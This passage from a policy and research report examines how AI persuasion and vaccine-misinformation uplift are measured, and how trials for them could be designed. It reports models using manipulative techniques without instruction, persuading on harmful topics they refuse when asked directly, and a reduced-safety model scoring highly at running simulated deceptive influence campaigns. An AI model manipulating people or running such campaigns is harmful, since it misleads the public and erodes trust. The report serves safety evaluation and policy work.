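Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much people change after talking to it. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check Gemini's replies for eight techniques, such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. They did this only for conversations about public policy, because they had checked the second model's accuracy only on that subject.

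Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate people and in 8.8% when given only a goal, so a model may manipulate people without being told to. People who talked with the instructed model encountered these techniques more than three times as often, but they were not significantly more likely to change their opinions or to act.

One possible reason is that the techniques add little to ordinary arguments. Even when instructed to manipulate, Gemini used none of them in about 70% of its replies. Some techniques may also put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change opinions less, while those with some other techniques tended to change them more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting its arguments.

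The experiments could also easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points. If participants were spread evenly, each version of Gemini discussed policy with about 1,100 people, and each measure of opinion change applied to only around half of them. In health, where manipulative instructions did make people switch preferences more often, nobody measured how often the model used manipulative techniques. Manipulative techniques may therefore still work in some cases, but counting them does not reliably predict how much people will change.

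### Tests of willingness

A model can be used to mislead people only if it complies with requests to do so. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which tests whether models will try to persuade. One model plays the persuader, another plays the person it is talking to, and an automated evaluator judges whether the first tried to change the other's beliefs or behaviour. The topics include conspiracy theories, controversial issues and clearly harmful subjects. Many models frequently tried to persuade on harmful subjects, including some on which they refused direct requests for help.

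Modi and colleagues found a similar gap for health disinformation, where Gemini refused direct requests but complied with nearly all indirect ones. Experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that models also differ in how readily they argue for conspiracy theories. A model's compliance rate in one setting may therefore be quite different from its rate in another.

Developers usually report the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable, the version open to the public, has more safeguards. Anthropic tested it with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable responded safely to 99.53% of them on Anthropic's own website, where the company gives it standing safety instructions, and to 94.67% through the interface for software developers, without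 those instructions. The share of unsafe responses was therefore about 11 times as high through the developer interface, which someone planning a disinformation campaign could choose to use.

Longer conversations are harder for models to handle. In a separate test on elections, Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 90% of longer conversations. It refused none of an equal number of single legitimate requests. Testing legitimate requests matters for health too, because a model that refused every question about vaccine side effects would produce no misinformation but would be useless to a worried parent.

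### Why a compliance rate does not measure harm

A low compliance rate gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who wants a false article can ask again. If a model complies with 5% of such requests and each attempt is independent, a person who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one article, which they can post as often as they like.

A high rate can exaggerate the danger because it doesn't measure what the model adds to the false articles already online, or whether anyone reads or believes its text.

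Teams also count compliance differently. Modi's reviewers did not count false claims that came with a correction or disclaimer. In its newest test conversations about influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as a failure, even if the model never completes the request. The same response could pass one test and fail the other, so rates from separate studies are a poor basis for ranking models.

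Compliance rates are still useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test, and for finding safeguards that don't work.

### Simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic also tests whether a model could run a whole disinformation campaign by itself. The model is given simulated social media platforms, where it can open accounts, publish posts and track how they perform over several weeks. The platforms sometimes ban its accounts or limit its activity, as real ones do. The test has two scenarios, neither of them about health. In one, the campaign tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tries to deepen divisions within a country.

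Anthropic tests a version of the model with reduced safety training, because refusals would prevent it from measuring what the model can do. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reports the median score at the hardest level. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 for the voting campaign and 28.5 for the divisive one, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The ordinary versions, with full safety training, refused to take part.

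Anthropic compares these results with two levels of risk. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. For the second level, it must also be able to build relationships with people, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

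Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude simulated the targets, so their reactions could not show whether real people would trust the model or keep a new belief. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones, which is another reason for caution about simulations.

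A simulated campaign tests whether a model can organise and run many accounts, which might put false vaccine claims in front of more people. Experiments on articles don't test this. The simulation doesn't measure how many real users would see the campaign or how well real platforms would block it.

Later models have been given the same kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and the outline of its system card in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again includes a section on influence campaigns.

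### Health in recent system cards

Most of the health-related tests in recent system cards address risks other than health misinformation. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and reports how well the models answer medical questions, but has no section on vaccines or health misinformation. Its test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, which may include some false health claims, but an overall score of 94.67% does not show how the model handled them.

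The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports on the quality of medical answers and on simulated conversations about mental health. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test based on how clinicians use AI, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found the new model made fewer factual errors in conversations where users had previously reported mistakes.

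These results matter for parents who ask a question about a vaccine, because a more accurate model is less likely to mislead them by accident. The results do not show what happens when someone asks the model for a false article or sets up a chatbot to argue against vaccination, since a model that can answer correctly can still write the opposite on request.

### What the developers' frameworks require

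Large developers publish frameworks that explain which dangerous abilities they watch for and what they do when a model has one. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and rated each risk on a scale from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now concentrates on three other areas of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework now covers an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm is immediate or irreversible.

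OpenAI says it prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support this rule, in an explanation quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The rule would not obviously cover the false claim that a vaccine causes autism. It also limits how people may use a model but does not measure how persuasive the model is.

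Fortune (2025) reports that Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators, or deal with it through its other policies. It also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given additional training for a particular purpose). His criticism was about safety in general, but it matters for persuasion because additional training has made models considerably more persuasive in experiments.

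In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, likely causing severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

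Before publicly releasing a model that reached this threshold, Google would have to add safeguards and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging that risk, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding one model does little if people can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others' releases to justify its own.

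Google's threshold also refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". A chatbot that talks parents out of a vaccine would fit, but a false article that a model writes and a person posts might not. The Google DeepMind experiments have the same limit, since Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess models as tools for producing content for influence campaigns.

Anthropic says the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, cover areas such as chemical and biological weapons but not manipulation. It addresses harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The two levels for influence campaigns come from this framework.

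### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers who sign to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must consider manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out.

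The Code describes the risk as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This could include a deliberate campaign against a vaccine, through articles or conversations. A chatbot's accidental error would probably not count, because it is not strategic.

Evaluations under the Code must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and their results should hold outside the test. Developers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as someone misusing it would. They must give testers a version with as few safeguards as possible, and test whether the model's safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Independent evaluators must usually take part too, unless the model is similar to one the developer has already found acceptable.

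The Code's evaluation standards do not require human participants, so a developer may be able to use simulated conversations instead. But a simulation can't establish how real people would react, as Anthropic's inconclusive result shows.

A developer could also argue that written vaccine misinformation falls outside the Code, because the Code covers risks specific to the most advanced models and even GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda. This argument is weaker for conversations and automated campaigns, where newer models appear more capable.

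| Framework | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | Tracked risk | Persuasion, rated from low to critical |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Not a tracked risk | Left to usage rules and other safeguards |
| Anthropic | In its compliance framework, but not among its thresholds for catastrophic risk | Running influence campaigns and manipulating people over time |
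| Google | Exploratory threshold | Changing beliefs and behaviour in interactions with the model |
| EU Code | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Strategic manipulation of large populations or decision-makers |

### Should persuasiveness affect whether a model is released?

If persuasion were a release criterion, a developer would have to delay a sufficiently persuasive model, restrict access to it or add safeguards. Mowshowitz considers persuasion one of the best parts of OpenAI's original framework and objects to its removal. One reason to include it is that developers can test a model before release, while outside researchers often publish their results after a newer model has replaced it. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't take them back if an experiment later shows that the model misleads people unusually well.

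The main argument against limiting how persuasive models can be is that persuasion is often useful. The ability that lets a model argue against a vaccine also helps it answer a parent's doubts, as GPT-4o did in the HPV trial, and a general limit could make models worse at answering them. Developers might do better to limit false or misleading persuasion, for instance with the truthfulness requirement that Costello and colleagues tested. That requirement mainly weakened the model's arguments for conspiracy theories.

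It is also unclear where developers should set the threshold. Gemini clearly outperformed information cards in finance but did worse than the cards on one measure in health. A threshold based on financial decisions might therefore block the release of a model that has little effect on vaccination, and one based on health might miss a model that is dangerous in another area. The results also depend on the country and the control condition, so two developers could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

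It is unclear whether the harm from vaccine misinformation is severe and fast enough for a framework about extreme risks. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because it expects such harm to develop slowly and society to be able to respond. HPV vaccine uptake recovered after a scare in Denmark, which supports this view, but it recovered much less in Japan. Even when confidence in a vaccine returns, people who caught a preventable disease in the meantime may not recover fully.

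These objections are stronger against a fixed limit than against testing. A developer could commit to measuring how well each major model can mislead people, and publishing the results, before anyone agrees on how much persuasion is too much. For vaccines, such tests would be most useful for chatbots that parents consult. A limit on persuasiveness would probably do less against false articles, since much older models could already write them about as persuasively as people do. Developers can do more against such articles by refusing requests for false content and detecting accounts that produce it in bulk.

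## Designing a trial that measures uplift for vaccine misinformation

None of the developers' tests compares false claims about a vaccine written by a model with those written by a person. A randomised trial could make that comparison, and researchers have already tried out most parts of such a trial on other topics.

### Uplift and the total effect

For a single message, uplift is the average intention to vaccinate among people who read misinformation written without the model, minus the average among people who read misinformation written with its help:

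U = M(human) − M(model)

M is average intent on a scale from 0 to 100. If U is positive, the model-assisted text lowers intent further than the human one. The total effect of the model-assisted text, T, uses a neutral text as the comparison:

T = M(neutral) − M(model)

Suppose intent to vaccinate averages 70 after a neutral text, 68.5 after a false text written by a person and 67.75 after a false text written with a model's help. The total effect of the model-assisted text is 2.25 points, but its uplift is only 0.75 points, because the person's text would have lowered intent by 1.5 points anyway. A trial also needs the neutral text, because without it an uplift of zero could mean either that both false texts do the same harm or that neither does any.

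*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the definition of uplift on an explicit risk model, which describes who might cause harm and how. For vaccine misinformation, that could be an untrained person posting on social media or a paid team running a website, and a result for the first may not hold for the second. The choice determines whom to recruit as writers, how long their texts should be and which tools they may use.

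### Writers first, then readers

In the first stage of the trial, researchers randomly assign writers to work with or without the model. In the second, they randomly assign each reader to a text written with the model, a text written without it, a neutral text or accurate information. The accurate text shows how much lower intent is after reading misinformation than after reading a health service's page, though researchers don't need it to calculate uplift.

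The closest existing study is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, including compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. A model produced another paragraph from each person's rating, notes or own text, and the person could edit it. Later, 7,996 other people read some of these paragraphs, 800 in all, without knowing who had written them. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 0 to 100 scale than the unassisted ones did.

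That average depends on how the researchers chose the paragraphs. Half came from cases where AI had hardly changed how readers saw the writer, and in those cases AI gave no significant advantage. Where AI had changed readers' view of the writer a lot, the advantage was 2.87 points. A vaccine trial should pick texts at random from all those the writers consider finished, so that the average describes their usual output.

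Each of these writers produced both versions, which makes the comparison more precise. But the model often worked from notes or a paragraph the person had already written, so the AI-assisted version included some of their unaided work. Randomly assigning each writer to only one method avoids this. The writers were also explaining their own opinions, whereas a misinformation trial needs people who are trying to persuade.

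The writers without the model should have access to a search engine and false posts already online, since anyone can copy those. They also need a reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their human persuaders large cash incentives and time to prepare, so that AI would not be more persuasive merely because people made little effort.

However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that bonuses may tempt participants to break the rules, and that people in a control group can use commercial AI outside the test. If a fifth of the writers without the model secretly used it, measured uplift would fall by about a fifth. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends activity logs or screen recordings to detect such use. It also recommends analyzing participants in the groups they were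 assigned to, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them.

The same rule applies when the model refuses to help. To measure uplift with the safeguards in place, researchers have to keep the writers it refused in the analysis, since dropping them would measure only what happens when the model complies. If the model helps half of the writers and its help adds 0.75 points, uplift across the whole group is about 0.4 points. Another group could use a version with fewer safeguards, to measure what the model adds for someone who gets round them. Researchers must keep the model's version fixed throughout the trial, because an update could change both its refusals and its writing.

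Both groups should work from the same list of claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. Otherwise, one group might do better because it chose a different claim. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues for choosing experimental materials mainly to rule out such alternative explanations, not to represent the materials left out. An uplift trial has to do both, because the decision to release a model concerns texts that nobody has written yet. Researchers can keep the claims and format the same for both groups and let the texts vary as they would in practice.

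### Time and cost

Uplift per message doesn't measure how fast people write. Researchers could measure speed by giving every writer the same number of hours and counting the finished texts. Suppose people working alone finish two posts an hour, each of which lowers intent by 1.5 points, and people with the model finish six, each of which lowers it by 1.4. Uplift per message is then −0.1 points. But if every post gets the same number of readers, an hour of work with the model does 2.8 times as much harm (6 × 1.4 = 8.4, compared with 2 × 1.5 = 3). If the extra posts reach no new readers, work with the model does slightly less harm than work without it. The trial should therefore report speed and persuasiveness separately.

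Researchers can also use the logs to calculate cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* expresses the saving as an inequality. In slightly different notation, a model is cheaper when

(c + w/R) / p < w/W

where c is the cost of generating a draft, w is the hourly wage, R is the number of drafts a person can read in an hour, p is the share of drafts that are usable and W is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. At $20 an hour, someone who writes four posts an hour costs $5 per post. If they can read 40 drafts an hour, each draft costs 1 cent to generate and half are usable, a post costs about $1.02.

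*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) cautions that a model may save money on tweets but not on long articles, where it is less reliable. The paper covers only savings, not any gain in quality. A two-stage trial would measure both for the same texts.

### How many readers

The number of readers depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages. In terms of Cohen's d, and before allowing for differences between texts, the number in each group is

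n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If the effect is half as large, the trial needs four times as many readers.

A trial needs fewer readers if it also asks about their intent to vaccinate before they read the text, because researchers can then adjust for differences that already existed. If the answers before and after reading have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many readers, which is 36% as many when r is 0.8. The table assumes a standard deviation of 30 points.

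| Effect to detect | On a 0–100 scale | Readers per group, asked once | Readers per group, asked before and after (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.24 | 7.2 points | 270 | 100 |
| d = 0.10 | 3 points | 1,570 | 570 |
| d = 0.05 | 1.5 points | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| d = 0.025 | 0.75 points | 25,100 | 9,040 |

The top row is the average effect of health misinformation on belief in Schmid and Bauer's meta-analysis. The 1.5 points in the third row match the total effect of one false post in the Facebook research. If a model's posts were 50% more effective than that, uplift would be 0.75 points. A trial large enough to show that a false post lowers intent can therefore still be far too small to measure uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when earlier results are lacking, but that would be much too optimistic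 for a single post about a vaccine.

The same guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would require about 1.7 times as many readers. They allow a looser level for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, which would include any adequate trial of single posts.

Asking the same question twice could affect the answers, since people may want to seem consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, with 13,163 Americans and six well-known experiments. Asking beforehand made the measured effects slightly smaller, but the gain in precision usually mattered more. Every group in a vaccine trial would answer both times, so asking beforehand would be unlikely to create false uplift, though it might hide a small effect.

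### How many texts

If researchers tested only one text from each group of writers, a difference between the texts' effects could just mean that one of the two writers was better. Recruiting more readers would make the estimate of that difference more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the groups differ.

People who read the same text also tend to answer more alike than people who read different ones. Statisticians call this clustering, and Rutterford and colleagues give a multiplier for the sample size:

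1 + (n − 1)ρ

n is the number of readers per text, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between texts. Even a small ρ raises the multiplier substantially when many people read each text. With 157 readers per text and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.56.

A trial can also have too few texts to detect the uplift, however many people read them. If the true effects of the texts in a group have a standard deviation equal to the uplift, the trial needs at least 16 texts per group. If the standard deviation is twice the uplift, it needs at least 63. The table shows how many readers a trial needs to detect an uplift of d = 0.05 when people answer before and after reading and the correlation between their two answers is 0.8.

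| Texts per group | Readers per group, if texts vary as much as the uplift | Readers per group, if they vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,500 | No number is enough |
| 50 | 3,290 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 2,680 | 6,080 |
| 400 | 2,350 | 2,680 |

Nobody knows how much false vaccine texts vary in their effect on intent, so a small pilot should estimate this first. The table's figures also depend on each text having a different writer. Posts by the same person will resemble each other, so 400 posts by 40 people provide less information than 400 posts by 400 people. Recruiting more writers is usually cheaper than recruiting thousands more readers.

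### Showing that uplift is too small to matter

A developer who hopes to show that a model adds nothing can't do so with a non-significant result. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better method. Researchers decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, for example anything between −1.5 and 1.5 points, and then test whether they can rule out effects outside that range. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the range.

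An estimated uplift of 0.2 points with an interval from −0.6 to 1.0 would pass this test. The same estimate with an interval from −1.8 to 2.2 would be inconclusive, although neither result differs significantly from zero.

Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary ones. If uplift is zero, Lakens calculates that a trial needs 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond d = 0.1 in either direction. Limits of 0.05 require about 6,850 per group, or 2,470 if the trial also collects a baseline answer that correlates 0.8 with the final one. A developer who only needs to show that a model is not much more harmful than a person can test the upper limit alone, which takes about 1,780 people per group with the same baseline. All these figures rise if texts vary in their effects.

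The result depends on where researchers set the limit. When they have no practical reason to choose one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be reasonable in basic research, but here it would give developers an incentive to run small trials. With 100 people per group, the limit would be about d = 0.41, which is larger than the total effect of the false article in Jolley and Douglas's trial. A model could pass even if its articles were twice as harmful as that one.

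### Intent, follow-up and behaviour

The main outcome should be intention to vaccinate, rated from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The average change doesn't show how many people moved from willing to unwilling, so researchers should count them too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 304 Americans, measured both how far each belief moved and whether it crossed to the other side. Some types of AI response moved beliefs but reversed them less often. Participants could not choose exactly 50, so everyone had to take a side. A vaccine trial should allow 50, because undecided parents are among the people it most needs to study.

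A trial of misinformation about a real vaccine can measure the immediate effect on people's intention to vaccinate, but not how long that effect would last without a correction. Researchers have to correct the false claims as soon as possible, because leaving people misinformed for six weeks about a vaccine they might need would be hard to justify. Further surveys after two and six weeks would therefore measure only what remains of the effect despite the correction.

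The trial should also measure behaviour. *What do we study when we study misinformation* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) found that few misinformation experiments have done so. The trial could offer readers a link for booking a vaccination and record who clicks it. Few people will click, so the trial would have to be large. If 10% click after a human-written text and 9% after a model-assisted one, detecting the difference takes about 13,500 readers per group, even if all texts of the same kind have the same effect. Anyone who doesn't click should see the link again after reading the correction.

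### Protecting the participants

*Unringing the bell*, a study of debriefing after a false-memory experiment, explains why misinformation research is ethically difficult. Researchers usually have to hide the study's purpose and that some of the material is false, so participants cannot give fully informed consent. Participants may also leave believing that vaccines are dangerous, or feel foolish and trust scientists less when they learn that the researchers deceived them.

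Researchers could tell participants in advance that they may see inaccurate health information and will receive corrections, and ask for their consent. This notice would probably make participants more suspicious and shrink the effects of the misinformation. The comparison would still be fair because every group would get the same notice, but detecting a smaller uplift would take more participants.

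Another option is to invent a disease and its vaccine, as in the trial with a fictitious virus, so that the misinformation can't lead participants to skip the vaccine it describes. However, a claim that regulators hid the harm from an invented vaccine could still reduce trust in real ones, so participants would need a correction. The total effect would probably also be larger than for an established vaccine. The ratio between the effects of model-assisted and human-written texts might carry over to real vaccines better than the effects in points, though nobody has tested this.

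Debriefing means telling participants which claims were false and correcting those claims. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, found that fewer than 30% of papers on misinformation reported any debriefing, and that hardly any checked whether it worked. Evidence on whether debriefing works is mixed. In *Debriefing works*, 1,547 people saw false stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, they believed the stories less, and the small effects on their health plans had disappeared. But *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that, after a standard debriefing, people who had seen political misinformation often remained worse informed than if they had never seen the misinformation.

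The quality of the debriefing may explain the difference. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes a thorough debriefing that told participants which medical claims were false and why. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Researchers running a vaccine trial should do at least as much, then measure intent again to check that it has returned to its starting level. Some people will close the survey early, so researchers should also send the correction to everyone who saw a false text.

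A trial that uses a real vaccine could lead some participants to miss a vaccination, and the number can be roughly estimated. With 2,260 readers in each of the two misinformation groups, 4,520 people see a false text. If this lowers the share who intend to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points and the debriefing does nothing, about 68 people no longer intend to vaccinate. If a third of them then miss a vaccination, that is about 23 people. A trial large enough to detect an uplift of 0.75 points would expose four times as many people, and about 90 would miss a vaccination under the same assumptions. Good debriefing should prevent most of this harm, but choosing the size of the trial is still an ethical decision.

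### Handling the texts

The writers would produce hundreds of false texts, and the results would show which ones worked best. Researchers should keep the texts on a secure system that writers can't copy from, and should not publish them, the instructions to the model or a ranking. This conflicts with open science, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to share all their materials. As a compromise, they could publish the anonymised answers and the analysis code, and let an independent group inspect the texts in private.

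*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work, offers a model for oversight. An ethics board approved the protocol, and the researchers registered their plans publicly. An advisory board of outside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing, and publication required its authorisation. The two funders each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. A trial on vaccine misinformation would need experts in public health and misinformation instead.

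### Testing accurate messages as a stand-in

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by having people write accurate messages in favour of a vaccine, some with the model's help and some without. Uplift would be how much more the model-assisted messages raised readers' intention to vaccinate than the unassisted ones did. Such a trial could use a real vaccine, follow readers for months and check their vaccination records.

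Testing accurate messages would be a good substitute for testing misinformation only if a model's advantage over people were the same for both. In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over people was larger when it argued for wrong answers, and DeepSeek appeared to have a lead only when it did so. A test of accurate messages alone would not have shown this. These experiments used conversations about quiz questions, so the results may differ for written texts about vaccines.

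A smaller trial could use an invented disease to test messages both for and against vaccination. If the model's advantage were similar for both, researchers would have more reason to rely on accurate messages in trials about real vaccines.

### Simulated participants

Developers might prefer to simulate readers with language models because it is cheap, fast and harms nobody, but simulations may not accurately estimate the size of an effect, which is what matters for uplift. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in a task about the accuracy of political headlines. The models could reproduce whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not necessarily its size or how it varied between groups.

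Simulations may also find effects that do not exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, simulated participants produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A developer could therefore conclude that a harmless model was dangerous. A developer could also miss a real effect, because simulated readers may detect false claims that many parents would not. Adding more simulated readers narrows the confidence interval but does not correct either error.

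Simulated participants are more useful for improving the questionnaire. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) have language models with varied invented backgrounds reason through a draft survey. The researchers then look for questions that the models interpret differently. In a survey about trust in scientists, a scientist would be rating their own group, while someone who sees science as politicised would be answering a question about politics, yet both might choose the same number. A question about whether vaccines are "safe" could have the same problem, and researchers could fix it before any real person took part.

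### From a result to a release threshold

A threshold should start from the harm that it is supposed to prevent. If L is the largest acceptable number of extra missed vaccinations, R the number of people who would read the model-assisted texts and c the share of lost intentions that lead to a missed vaccination, the largest acceptable uplift in percentage points is

U(max) = 100 × L / (R × c)

Suppose the limit is 1,000 missed vaccinations a year and c is one third. The table shows the acceptable uplift and how many readers per group a trial would need to rule out a larger one. The table assumes that the true uplift is zero, that baseline and final answers correlate at 0.8, and that all texts have the same effect.

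| People who read the texts in a year | Largest acceptable uplift | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.5 points | 1,780 |
| 2 million | 0.15 points | 178,000 |
| 20 million | 0.015 points | 17.8 million |

If ten times as many people will read the texts, an uplift per message one-tenth as large matters, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many trial readers. A trial can therefore rule out a large uplift per message, but not the tiny one that would matter if tens of millions of people read the texts. For campaigns of that size, limits on mass posting would be more useful than a threshold for persuasiveness.

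Where a trial is feasible, its confidence interval could guide the decision to release the model. If the whole interval is below the limit, the developer has no reason to delay the release on these grounds. If the whole interval is above it, the developer should add safeguards and repeat the trial with them. If the interval includes the limit, the trial doesn't settle the question, and someone has to decide beforehand whether the model may be released in that case. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that regulators and designers do not currently use uplift studies for a single "go/no-go" answer. A vaccine trial would probably also be one piece of evidence, alongside compliance rates and what is known about reach.

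The comparison group also affects the decision. If the comparison writers can use last year's model, each release may add only a little uplift, but these small increases could add up to a large one. If they use no AI at all, the measured uplift includes help that anyone can already get elsewhere. Including both groups would measure both the latest increase and the total.

A developer has an interest in a generous limit, so it should not set the limit alone. Nobody should set it after seeing the results. Public health experts are better placed to judge how many missed vaccinations are too many, since that depends on the disease and on how close a community is to an outbreak. A regulator could then make the limit binding. In Europe, the regulator could build on the Code of Practice, whose signatories already have to assess harmful manipulation. Agreeing on who should decide would be harder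 in the United States, because federal health policy has become less supportive of some vaccines. More people might trust an independent board with members from several countries, but developers would have to agree to follow its decisions.
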